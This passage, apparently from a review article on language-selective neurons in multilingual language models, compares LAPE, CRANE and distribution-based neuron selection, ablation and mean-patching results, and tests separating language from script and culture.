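| French-selective | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish-selective | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Removing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons barely changes it. After the Chinese neurons were removed, one answer to a question in simplified Chinese was a jumble of traditional Chinese characters and English phrases. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.01, but removing the French neurons also lowers it to 2.29. Similarly, removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score almost as much as removing the French neurons does.

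This also happens between unrelated languages. Across all six languages, removing a language's own neurons lowers its free-writing score by 1.39 points on average, about twice the 0.63 points lost when another language's neurons are removed. Removing random neurons lowers scores by less than 0.01 on average, though individual scores move by up to 0.26 in either direction. The neuron counts also suggest that languages share neurons. LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons in this model, but the sets for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 sets on average.

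The English set is the smallest, with 836 neurons against 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other languages. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training data, and Tang and colleagues speculate that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The count could also be low because LAPE misses English neurons.

Tang and colleagues also report that the selected neurons are mostly in the first and last layers, in a lopsided U shape. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the second of 80 layers has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. They propose that the early layers convert every language into a common representation and the late layers convert it back into the words of one language. Their finding that the model represents a sentence and its translations most similarly in the middle layers fits this explanation, but they did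 not test the explanation by removing the early and late neurons separately.

The U shape is not universal either. Their own counts for BLOOM show no language-selective neurons in the first four of its 30 layers and a steep rise towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3% of the neurons LAPE identifies are in the first four layers and 67% are in the last eight, according to the layer counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons concentrate in the final layers, while those for English and code are spread evenly. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives the answer "Everywhere" in its subtitle. For neurons chosen by firing rate, concentration near the output is a more consistent finding than the U shape, and it is in those layers that a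 model has to settle on the words of a particular language.

### Understanding a language and producing it

Perplexity and free writing both measure how well a model produces words in a language. A model might become bad at this and still understand what it reads. Mondal and colleagues provide initial evidence on whether this happens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, in which it answers a question about a passage.

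Setting the target language's LAPE neurons to zero hardly changed accuracy on the classification task. In Llama, accuracy went from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese, 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu. On question answering, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 56% to 33% in Chinese. In Mistral Nemo, the share for Chinese fell from 47% to 14%. Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that zeroing does not degrade task performance much therefore holds only for the classification task and for a second set of neurons that they chose by another method. LAPE neurons may matter mainly for writing the answer in the right language, which would explain the contrast between the tasks. However, these figures have no random control.

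Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue more directly that a neuron's preference for a language does not show that the model needs that neuron. They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. Removing LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered accuracy from 0.3470 to 0.3410, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.3165. By this measure, the neurons LAPE picks matter less for Chinese than randomly chosen ones.

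Le and Li instead select neurons by their contribution to the model's output, using *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method divides the score the model gives its prediction backwards among the units that produced it. If the score is 4 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. The method then divides each neuron's share among the units that fed into it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Repeating this over many texts gives every neuron a distribution of relevance values $R$ for each language.

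To find the neurons that belong to a language, Le and Li compare the *kurtosis* of these distributions, which measures how far the values are concentrated in rare extremes:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They rescale the values within each layer and look for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

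This statistic may not find the neurons needed for a language. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the other half, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Selecting for high kurtosis therefore favours neurons that matter a lot on a few texts over those that matter on many. Le and Li use it only to find candidates, which they then test by ablation.

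They grade each ablation with a score called LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop in accuracy on the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest drop on any other language, and $S_\ell$ the accuracy of the intact model on the target. Gains count as a drop of zero. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

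High precision means that the damage stays in the target language, and high recall means that it is large. The main results are as follows:

| Neurons removed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
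| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| Random, scored for Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |

Vietnamese has the best score. Its accuracy falls by 0.1489, while the largest drop for any other language is 0.1062, for English. Precision is 0.1489 / 0.2551 = 0.584, recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400, and F1 is 0.4747.

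English also depends on the Vietnamese neurons. Removing them lowers English accuracy from 0.4579 to 0.3517, nearly as low as the 0.3483 that results from removing the English neurons. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so English loses about half of its margin over chance. Vietnamese drops to 0.2233, about the level of guessing. The English set is no more specific, as removing it lowers accuracy in each language by about 24% of its original value. Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits the Vietnamese set but overstates the selectivity of the English one.

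The method fails for Chinese. Removing the Chinese neurons lowers Vietnamese accuracy by 0.0378 and Chinese accuracy by only 0.0156. The resulting score, 0.0779, is about half the score for random neurons, which contradicts Le and Li's summary that CRANE beats both baselines in every setting. A low score also means little, since three random sets of neurons scored 0.06 to 0.15.

A more basic problem is that each language has its own benchmark. MMLU and C-Eval test knowledge of school and university subjects, while Belebele, the Vietnamese benchmark, tests understanding of a short passage given with the question. Neurons that help the model use a passage would therefore look specific to Vietnamese even if they worked the same way in every language. Belebele exists in 122 languages, so Le and Li could have used it for all three.

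Their strongest evidence comes from a transfer test. They identified neurons in the base model, then removed the same neurons from LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version further trained for conversation. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 0.4067 to 0.2867 and English only from 0.4720 to 0.4427. However, when the chat model answered open questions, removing the English set hurt Vietnamese more than English. On the 10-point scale, Vietnamese fell from 7.01 to 3.24 and English from 7.99 to 5.94.

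The same tests cast some doubt on LAPE's effect on writing. Removing its Chinese neurons lowered the chat model's Chinese score only from 6.83 to 6.73, whereas Tang and colleagues had found a drop of 1.84 points in a base model ten times as large. Le and Li did not reselect the LAPE neurons for the chat model, which may account for part of the difference. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, for which they did select the neurons, the Chinese score rose from 2.37 to 2.67.

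Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, had already tested understanding and writing separately. They also select neurons by contribution, but more simply. They measure how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is removed, and select the neurons whose effect exceeds a threshold on every text in a sample of the language. They count a row or column of any parameter matrix as a neuron, including the attention matrices.

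Removing about 0.13% of these units made two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Mistral, unable to summarise news in the language concerned. The average score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, based on overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Removing the same number of random neurons had no effect. This is the largest effect of any ablation in this line of work, but the comparison does not include how removing one language's neurons affects each of the other languages. The selection rule picks neurons that always matter for French, for example, whether or not they matter less for other languages, so it would also pick neurons that every language needs.

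Zhao and colleagues removed the language-selective neurons from one group of layers at a time and compared the effect on English with the average effect on five other languages. On XQuAD, their test of understanding, removing the neurons from the first layers lowered Vicuna's score by 0.5 points in English and 7.9 in the other languages, and Mistral's by 0.9 and 7.4. Removing them from the last layers lowered either model's scores by about one point at most. This is good evidence that the early layers do something needed for reading French or Chinese but not English, although Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between layer groups by performance on the Chinese part of the same test.

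The neurons selected in the middle layers were much less specific, and the label "language-specific" does not fit them. Removing them lowered Vicuna's XQuAD scores by about 15 points in both English and the other languages. Removing only those in the middle layers' attention lowered scores on a test of common knowledge by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in the other languages.

The evidence about writing is weaker. Removing neurons from the last layers lowered the summary scores in the other languages by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, and did not harm English. Zhao and colleagues take this to confirm that the last layers turn the answer back into the user's language. But they did not run the summary test with neurons removed from the early or middle layers, so we don't know whether the last layers matter most. The drop is also much smaller than the near-total loss in the first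 experiment. They explain that this time they did not remove the neurons associated with English. Most of the original damage must therefore have come either from other layers or from neurons that the language shares with English.

### Comparing whole distributions of activity

LAPE describes neurons that several languages share poorly, and this led to an intermediate proposal. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, divide neurons into three classes by the number of languages in which their firing rate passes the threshold. Language-specific neurons pass it in one language, language-related neurons in several, and general neurons in all. They also build the strength of a neuron's response into its score:

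$$\text{score} = \text{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p^k .$$

With λ = 0.341, the value for Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron that fires on 70% of French tokens scores 0.91 and the nearly silent one with the same LAPE scores 1.12. In a model trained for mathematics in ten languages, removing both a language's specific neurons and its related neurons, which it shares with other languages, reduced performance in that language more than removing the specific ones alone. Performance in other languages fell little. Removing more neurons should do more harm, so only a comparison of equal-sized sets could show that the related neurons matter as much as the specific ones. Correct answers in the wrong language also counted as errors, so the results don't separate a loss of mathematical ability from a loss of control over the output language.

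Both scores still reduce a neuron's activity to whether it is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* identifies two kinds of difference between languages that this misses. A neuron can distinguish languages while below zero, because Llama and most of the other models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets small negative values through. A neuron can also be positive in every language and still take clearly different values in one of them.

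The new method therefore compares the full distributions of a neuron's activation. If $p^k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ on texts in language $k$, the overlap coefficient of two languages is

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\, dv ,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 1 and 3 on English text, and between 2.5 and 4.5 on text in each of the other languages. Both densities are 0.5, they coincide from 2.5 to 3, and the overlap is 0.25. LAPE would give this neuron its maximum score of 1.95, because it is always above zero.

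The selection then works in three steps:

1. For each neuron, try every way of splitting the seven languages into two groups, and choose the split that makes the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other as small as possible.
2. Keep the neuron if this largest overlap is below a threshold, which is 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and admits the lowest 1%.
3. Assign the neuron to the smaller group. If the group has one member, it is a single-language neuron, and otherwise a multi-language neuron.

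The intervention changes too. Instead of zero, the selected neurons receive their average activation over the languages outside the group, a form of mean ablation that the paper calls mean patching. In Llama-3.1-8B the damage per neuron to the target language, averaged over seven languages, was 4.9 times as high as with LAPE, even with LAPE's neurons patched in the same way. The table gives the increase in negative log-likelihood on the target language, in nats, for both kinds of intervention:

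| Language | Number of neurons (LAPE / new) | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | New method, zero | New method, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 / 780 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
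| Indonesian | 1,057 / 915 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

Mean-patching the neurons that the new method selects raises the negative log-likelihood by an average of 1.198 nats on the target language, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.3, and by only 0.006 nats on the other languages. The new method and LAPE have 989 selected neurons in common. Patching the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selects has little effect on the target language and affects the other languages more than patching the rest does, so most of the neurons in LAPE's set seem unnecessary.

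But much of the advantage comes from using mean patching instead of zero ablation. With zero ablation, the same calculation gives 2.4 times the damage per neuron instead of 4.9, and the new method's average total damage is slightly lower than LAPE's (0.37 nats against 0.41). The paper's figures show a fourfold difference between the two interventions for French and an elevenfold one for Spanish, although its text describes their results as similar in every language but English. The average activation of the Spanish neurons on the other six languages is −0.01, so zero and the mean are almost the same for a typical Spanish neuron, and the difference must come from neurons far from that average. The advantage also varies between models. In Qwen3-4B, mean patching does an average of 1.85 nats of damage with the new method and 1.61 with LAPE.

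Most of the 188 neurons that the paper presents as English neurons missed by LAPE are nearly off for English and on for the other languages. Patching them does raise the negative log-likelihood on English by 1.466 nats, but 70% of them have a negative average activation on English text, and the average over the whole set is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. The method labels them English only because English is the smaller of the two groups.

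Setting these neurons to zero does almost nothing to English, so the model does not rely on their activity to process English text. Mean patching switches them on at the level they would have for a foreign language, which harms English because the model receives a signal that normally accompanies other languages. Consistent with this, patching the ones with negative averages during writing tends to switch the model out of English. LAPE cannot detect this mechanism, which is real but resembles a marker for "not English" more than a store of English. This also weakens Tang and colleagues' inference from the small English set, since LAPE misses neurons that mark English by being inactive.

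The greater damage from mean patching evidently depends on which neurons change, not just on how far they move. As a control, the researchers drew random neurons from the same layers and shifted each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart in the selected set. This raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.013 nats, both on the target language and on the others, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

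The method also works better with the gated feed-forward networks of recent models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. LAPE uses only the first factor. The product is positive about half the time in every layer and every language, so its firing rate says almost nothing about language. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead, the ratio of damage on the target language to damage elsewhere fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, but only from 273.7 to 193.9 for the new method.

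In the table, Chinese has only 27 neurons of its own, and patching them does almost no damage, because 93% of the neurons that distinguish Chinese also distinguish at least one other language. The largest shared set consists of 232 neurons that distinguish both Chinese and Japanese, and it contains 58% of the neurons that distinguish Chinese. Patching it raises the negative log-likelihood by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Tang and colleagues had seen that the sets for the two languages overlap, and this experiment finds that the model needs the shared neurons for both. The Chinese and Japanese set is also the largest shared set in Aya-23-8B, a model designed for multilingual use. Unlike Chinese, Japanese also has many neurons of its own (247), and patching those does considerable harm.

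French and Spanish share 129 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but each also has more than 600 of its own, and patching the shared set has little effect. This seems hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that removing the neurons for one of these languages also damaged writing in the other. But their LAPE sets could include the same neurons under both languages, and they graded whole answers from a different model, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

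The new experiments also fix the main weakness of Le and Li's tests by using the same benchmark for all languages. On Belebele, Llama-3.1-8B answers 47.0% of questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 25%. Mean patching a language's neurons lowers accuracy in that language by 4.94 points with the new selection and 2.75 with LAPE. With either method, accuracy in the other languages falls by less than 0.1 points. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that the model reasons through in the target language, the drops are 9.44 and 6.96 points. Mean patching LAPE's Japanese neurons alone lowers MGSM accuracy by 23.6 points, so Le and Li's near-zero results for LAPE do not hold for every model and task.

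The new selection thus removes 22% of the margin over chance in reading comprehension while more than tripling the perplexity. Both can happen because Belebele compares the probabilities a model gives to four answers in the same language. If patching makes every Japanese word less likely by about the same factor, answers of similar length keep their ranking and the model's choice doesn't change. The remaining 78% of the margin could therefore rest on neurons that several languages share, or on Japanese-specific components that none of these methods selects.

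## Whether language-selective neurons track language or script

A neuron that fires mostly on Hindi text need not respond to Hindi as a language. It may respond to the letters of Devanagari, the script Hindi uses, or to a few tokens that are frequent in Hindi. It may also respond to a topic, if the Hindi sample covers different subjects from the others. All of these would produce the same high firing rate on Hindi, so researchers change one property of the text at a time and see whether the neuron still fires. The table shows what to expect from a neuron of each kind:

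| The neuron responds to | Same sentences in English | Hindi in Latin letters | Hindi with its words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi as a language | silent | active | active |
| Devanagari letters | silent | silent | active |
| Frequent Hindi tokens | silent | silent | active |
| A topic | active | active | active |
| Hindi word order | silent | active | silent |

Romanization rewrites a text in Latin letters, which changes the script but keeps the language. It also changes the tokens, so it can't show whether a neuron responds to the letters or to the tokens. Shuffling the words identifies neurons that depend on word order, but it can't show whether a neuron tracks language or script, since shuffled Hindi is still Hindi in Devanagari.

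### Romanizing and shuffling the text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues made both changes in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with the most detailed results for the smallest. Their romanization experiments use eleven languages, including Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, English and Spanish. The text comes from FLORES+, a collection of sentences translated into many languages, so the topics are the same in every language.

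Verma and colleagues used a rule-based program to convert the non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, once with diacritics and once without. The Hindi word for fish, which speakers usually romanize as *machli*, becomes *machalī* in the first version and *machali* in the second. They then ran LAPE separately on the native texts and on each romanized version, and did the same for sparse-autoencoder features. They compared the selected sets by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both. Two sets of 100 neurons with 46 in common have a similarity of 46/154, or about 0.3.

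The similarity between a language's native and romanized neuron sets was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. The romanized sets had near-zero overlap with the English set, so romanized text did not activate the English neurons instead. Verma and colleagues call the native and romanized sets "near-disjoint", which fits the smaller model better than the larger one. If the two sets are equal in size, a similarity of 0.25 means that they share 40% of their neurons. Verma and colleagues also conclude that the separation persists at larger scale, although the similarity more than doubled.

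The shuffling test randomized the word order of each sentence and selected the neurons again. The similarity between the two selections averaged about 0.60, and was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. But Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and the description of the procedure mentions no tool for finding word boundaries. If the program split sentences at spaces, it left most text in these three languages unchanged. Korean and Russian use spaces, so their results are better evidence that the selected neurons depend little on word order.

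A more serious problem with the romanization result is that Verma and colleagues romanized all the non-Latin languages together, and a LAPE score depends on which languages are compared, as Mondal and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script. If it fires on 5% of the tokens in each of the other ten languages, its score is 1.74 nats. If romanizing the others raises their rates to 40%, its score becomes 2.39, almost the maximum of 2.40, and LAPE no longer selects it, even though its response to Hindi hasn't changed.

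The English neurons show that this happened. English already uses Latin letters, so its text was the same in every run. Yet Verma and colleagues found a group of English neurons that LAPE selected only in the native-script run. These neurons can only have dropped out because the texts in the other languages changed. Verma and colleagues could have avoided the problem by romanizing Hindi and leaving the other ten languages unchanged, or by measuring how the neurons selected on native-script Hindi respond to romanized Hindi.

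The two romanized versions also shared few neurons with each other, only slightly more than either shared with the native text. This counts against script as the explanation, because a neuron that detects Latin script should respond to both *machalī* and *machali*. Their different spellings produce different tokens, so the selected neurons may depend more on particular tokens than on script. One way to separate these two influences is a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) use such ciphers, along with romanization and phonetic spelling, to separate the effects of shared script, tokens and sounds, but they study the performance of multilingual models.

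A model may also fail to recognise romanized Hindi as Hindi. Verma and colleagues try to exclude this by having the models translate into English. They score the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation:

| Source text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Hindi, romanized | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
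| Russian, native | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Russian, romanized | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Japanese, native | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Japanese, romanized | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The larger models understand romanized Russian nearly as well as Russian in Cyrillic, so poor understanding probably doesn't explain the separation for Russian. Llama-3.2-1B, the source of most of the detailed results, understands little romanized Hindi. Of the two Llama models, the one that translates better also has more neuron overlap, as expected if poor understanding caused part of the separation.

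Verma and colleagues also tested whether the neurons predict properties of the languages, using lang2vec, a resource that describes languages by family, grammar and phonology. For each neuron, they fitted a regression to predict a property from the neuron's average activation in each language, then scored it on held-out languages. Neurons selected in both scripts predicted the properties best, while neurons selected on both normal and shuffled text had no such advantage. In Llama-3.2-1B's sparse-autoencoder features, language family was predictable from the early layers and phonology mainly in the deepest ones.

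If the probes used the same eleven languages, each of the five test groups held only two or three of them. Reporting the best score within each family of properties also favours chance matches. The result therefore only tentatively suggests that a minority of the selected neurons track something about a language that stays the same when the script changes.

### Interventions on the two kinds of neurons

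To test which neurons matter to the models' performance, Verma and colleagues intervened on neurons and measured perplexity on 100 sentences per language. They first zero-ablated the neurons that LAPE had selected on both normal and shuffled text. This multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1.06 for an equal number of random neurons. In Llama-3-8B the factors were 4.35 and 1.02. Ablating the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected only on normal text multiplied perplexity by only 1.08 in the smaller model.

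They conclude that models rely most on neurons whose selection does not depend on word order. But this group is probably about three times as large as the group whose selection does depend on it, because an average similarity of 0.60 means that about three quarters of a language's neurons are still selected after shuffling. Each group has a random control of its own size, but this does not make the two groups comparable with each other. The effect also varies by language. For Chinese, the factor was about 1.2 in both Llama models. For English and French, it was 1.12 in the smaller model and slightly below 1 in the larger one, which means no damage.

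The second intervention concerns script. Here Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with their averages on English text, and those of English neurons with their averages on Hindi text. They did this separately for the neurons that LAPE selected only on native text and for those it selected on both native and romanized text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its original value:

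| Text and neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, native and romanized | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, native only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, native and romanized | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the Llama models, replacing the native-only neurons changes perplexity much more than replacing the others, and replacing random neurons leaves it within about 5% of its original value. But the direction of the effect is inconsistent. Replacing the native-only Hindi neurons cuts perplexity by more than two thirds in the smaller model and raises it almost eightfold in the larger one. The English results also reverse between the two models.

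Verma and colleagues attribute the ratio of 0.31 to language switching. They found that many of the altered model's continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English, to which the model gives a higher probability. This would explain a lower perplexity on text that the altered model wrote itself, but their description of the measure refers to the FLORES+ sentences. On a fixed Hindi sentence, a model that switches to English should have a higher perplexity, because it gives more probability to English words where Hindi ones follow. They also attribute the ratio of 7.74 to switching, this time into languages such as Bengali. Because they use switching to explain both a large fall and a large rise in perplexity, neither ratio gives that explanation much support. The continuations are more informative than the ratios, and they indicate that these neurons help determine the output language.

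The perplexities also look wrong. Ablating the order-stable English neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity by a factor of 1.116, or 272 points, which implies a perplexity of about 2,350 before ablation. The other English results for this model imply nearly the same figure. An intact model of this size should have a perplexity in the tens at most on ordinary English prose. Something in the measurement must have inflated the values, so a ratio below 1 may partly mean that ablation reduced this unexplained excess.

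The random-neuron controls in Gemma-2-2B vary too much to help answer this question. Removing random neurons multiplied perplexity on Chinese by 0.15 in one comparison and by 3.15 in another. The very small p-values are based on differences between sentences, so they do not account for how much the result depends on which random neurons were drawn.

Some of the text produced after the first intervention is better evidence for a role of script. With the order-stable Hindi neurons set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" in Devanagari except for *edar* in the middle, which was in Latin letters. The Latin letters continue the same word, so the model still had the right word but did not keep to one script. Verma and colleagues did not see such mixing within words after removing random neurons. They present selected examples rather than a count, but a loss of grammar or vocabulary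 would not produce this error.

The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on script. According to the main text, neurons that are stable under changes of script or word order are necessary for generation. According to the appendix, neurons that are stable under romanization are not causally important, and script-related neurons matter most. The Llama results fit the appendix better. In Gemma, replacing the script-stable Hindi neurons more than doubled perplexity, which fits the main text, but the unstable controls make this result hard to trust.

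The title's claim is therefore broader than the evidence. Verma and colleagues show that the set of neurons LAPE selects changes greatly with spelling, and that some of these neurons affect which script the model writes. Because they used LAPE, they did not examine the neurons that respond alike in all languages. They also did not test the model on romanized Hindi after ablating the neurons selected on native-script Hindi, which would be the most direct test of whether one set of neurons serves both scripts.

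### Whether the scripts share meaning

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether a word's meaning has the same form inside the model in either script. They adapted the patching method of Dumas and colleagues to translation prompts in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. Suppose the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Hindi word for "elephant", and the target prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Malayalam word for "sun". The researchers would then copy the residual stream at the last token of the Hindi word into the matching position of the Malayalam word, from a chosen layer onward. If the model answers *elefante* instead of *sole*, the copied vectors carry the meaning of "elephant" in a form that the rest of the model can use.

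They ran this patching experiment on 200 samples, with the Hindi word first in Devanagari and then in Latin letters. For each script, they plotted the probability of the source word's meaning in Italian against the layer where patching began. The two curves almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) below 0.01. The same was true when they averaged vectors from prompts in several Indian languages. These comparisons use averages, which could hide differences for individual words.

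This is compatible with the low neuron overlap, because the two experiments measure different things. Verma and colleagues examined neurons chosen for differing between languages, while Saji and colleagues examined whether a whole vector carries a word's meaning. A model can have separate neurons for reading two scripts and still arrive at the same representation of an elephant. The patching result would be the same if the model treated romanized Hindi as a separate language but shared word meanings across languages, so it can't show that the model has a single representation of Hindi as a language.

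The experiments also differ in spelling and model size. Saji and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model and a romanization system that imitates how native speakers write. Most of the neuron experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model and rule-based spellings, both of which make shared representations less likely to appear.

Saji and colleagues report a second link between the scripts, which they found by applying the model's final conversion from vectors to token scores at intermediate layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. When the model was writing a word in native script, fragments of the romanized word sometimes appeared in the last ten layers, before the native letters. This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese. Like a probe, the logit lens only reads information out, so it doesn't show that the model has to pass through a romanized form.

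Other evidence for overlap comes from Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters that correspond almost exactly. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the sparse-autoencoder features active at the end of a sentence in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Same-sentence similarity rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Karne counted all active features, including those active in every language, which explains much of the contrast with the low overlap of language-selective units. The experiment used only 30 sets of sentences and included no intervention.

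Shared features may still respond unevenly to different scripts. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features labeled with a meaning failed to respond to it more often when Serbian was written in Cyrillic than when it was written in Latin script.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) changed the script of a model's output while keeping the language fixed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a Hindi prompt in Devanagari and copied the activations of five attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention component, into a run on the same prompt in Latin letters. When they did this at every generated token, the output changed to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying the activations of five random heads never changed the script. Ten heads that they had identified using Arabic also switched the script of Russian and Greek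 output, so this mechanism is not tied to one language or alphabet.

These heads are close to sufficient for producing Devanagari, as long as the rest of the model runs normally. They are not necessary in most cases, since zeroing the top ten switched only 20% of native-script outputs to Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues leave open whether language-selective neurons compute the signal that these heads pass on. Their experiment establishes that researchers can change the script of a model's output without changing its language.

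### Separating culture from language

Topic is harder to separate from language. Parallel sentences hold topic constant, but ordinary Persian text is more likely than Danish text to mention Persian poetry or customs. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to culture but not to language. They studied English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

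They first selected language neurons by running LAPE on Wikipedia, then applied the same entropy score to 69 datasets with cultural content, such as proverbs, poetry, social norms and survey answers. They labelled a neuron a "pure" culture neuron if it was selected on the cultural texts but not on Wikipedia in the associated language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure.

Namazifard and Galke zero-ablated each group of neurons and measured perplexity on held-out cultural texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as removing all the culture neurons. The increase was mostly limited to texts from the targeted culture, and removing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect. They conclude that much of a model's cultural knowledge can be separated from how it processes language.

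The ablation shows that the neurons matter for these texts, but not that culture is the reason. Each culture in the experiment has its own language, so a neuron for informal Danish would be mistaken for a neuron for Danish culture. The cultural datasets also include dialects, slang and dialogue, which differ from Wikipedia in language as well as content. Some neurons may count as pure only because they narrowly missed the 1% cutoff on Wikipedia. Running the selection on two sets of non-cultural Danish texts would show how many neurons change for reasons unrelated to culture.

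Namazifard and Galke also measured the damage only on the cultural texts. If the pure neurons are independent of language, removing the Danish ones should barely affect the model's performance on a Danish article about chemistry but should worsen it on an English text about Danish customs.

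## Raising the activity of language-selective neurons and features

An ablation can show that a model needs certain neurons to write French. To test whether those neurons are enough to produce French, researchers force them to be active when the model would normally write in another language, and check whether the output switches to French. The rest of the network keeps running in these experiments, so they test only whether activating the neurons is enough in an otherwise working model.

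### Units that detect a language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the experiment that several later studies build on. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and recorded every unit's average activation on each text. They then used *average precision* to score how well a unit's average activation identifies texts in a given language.

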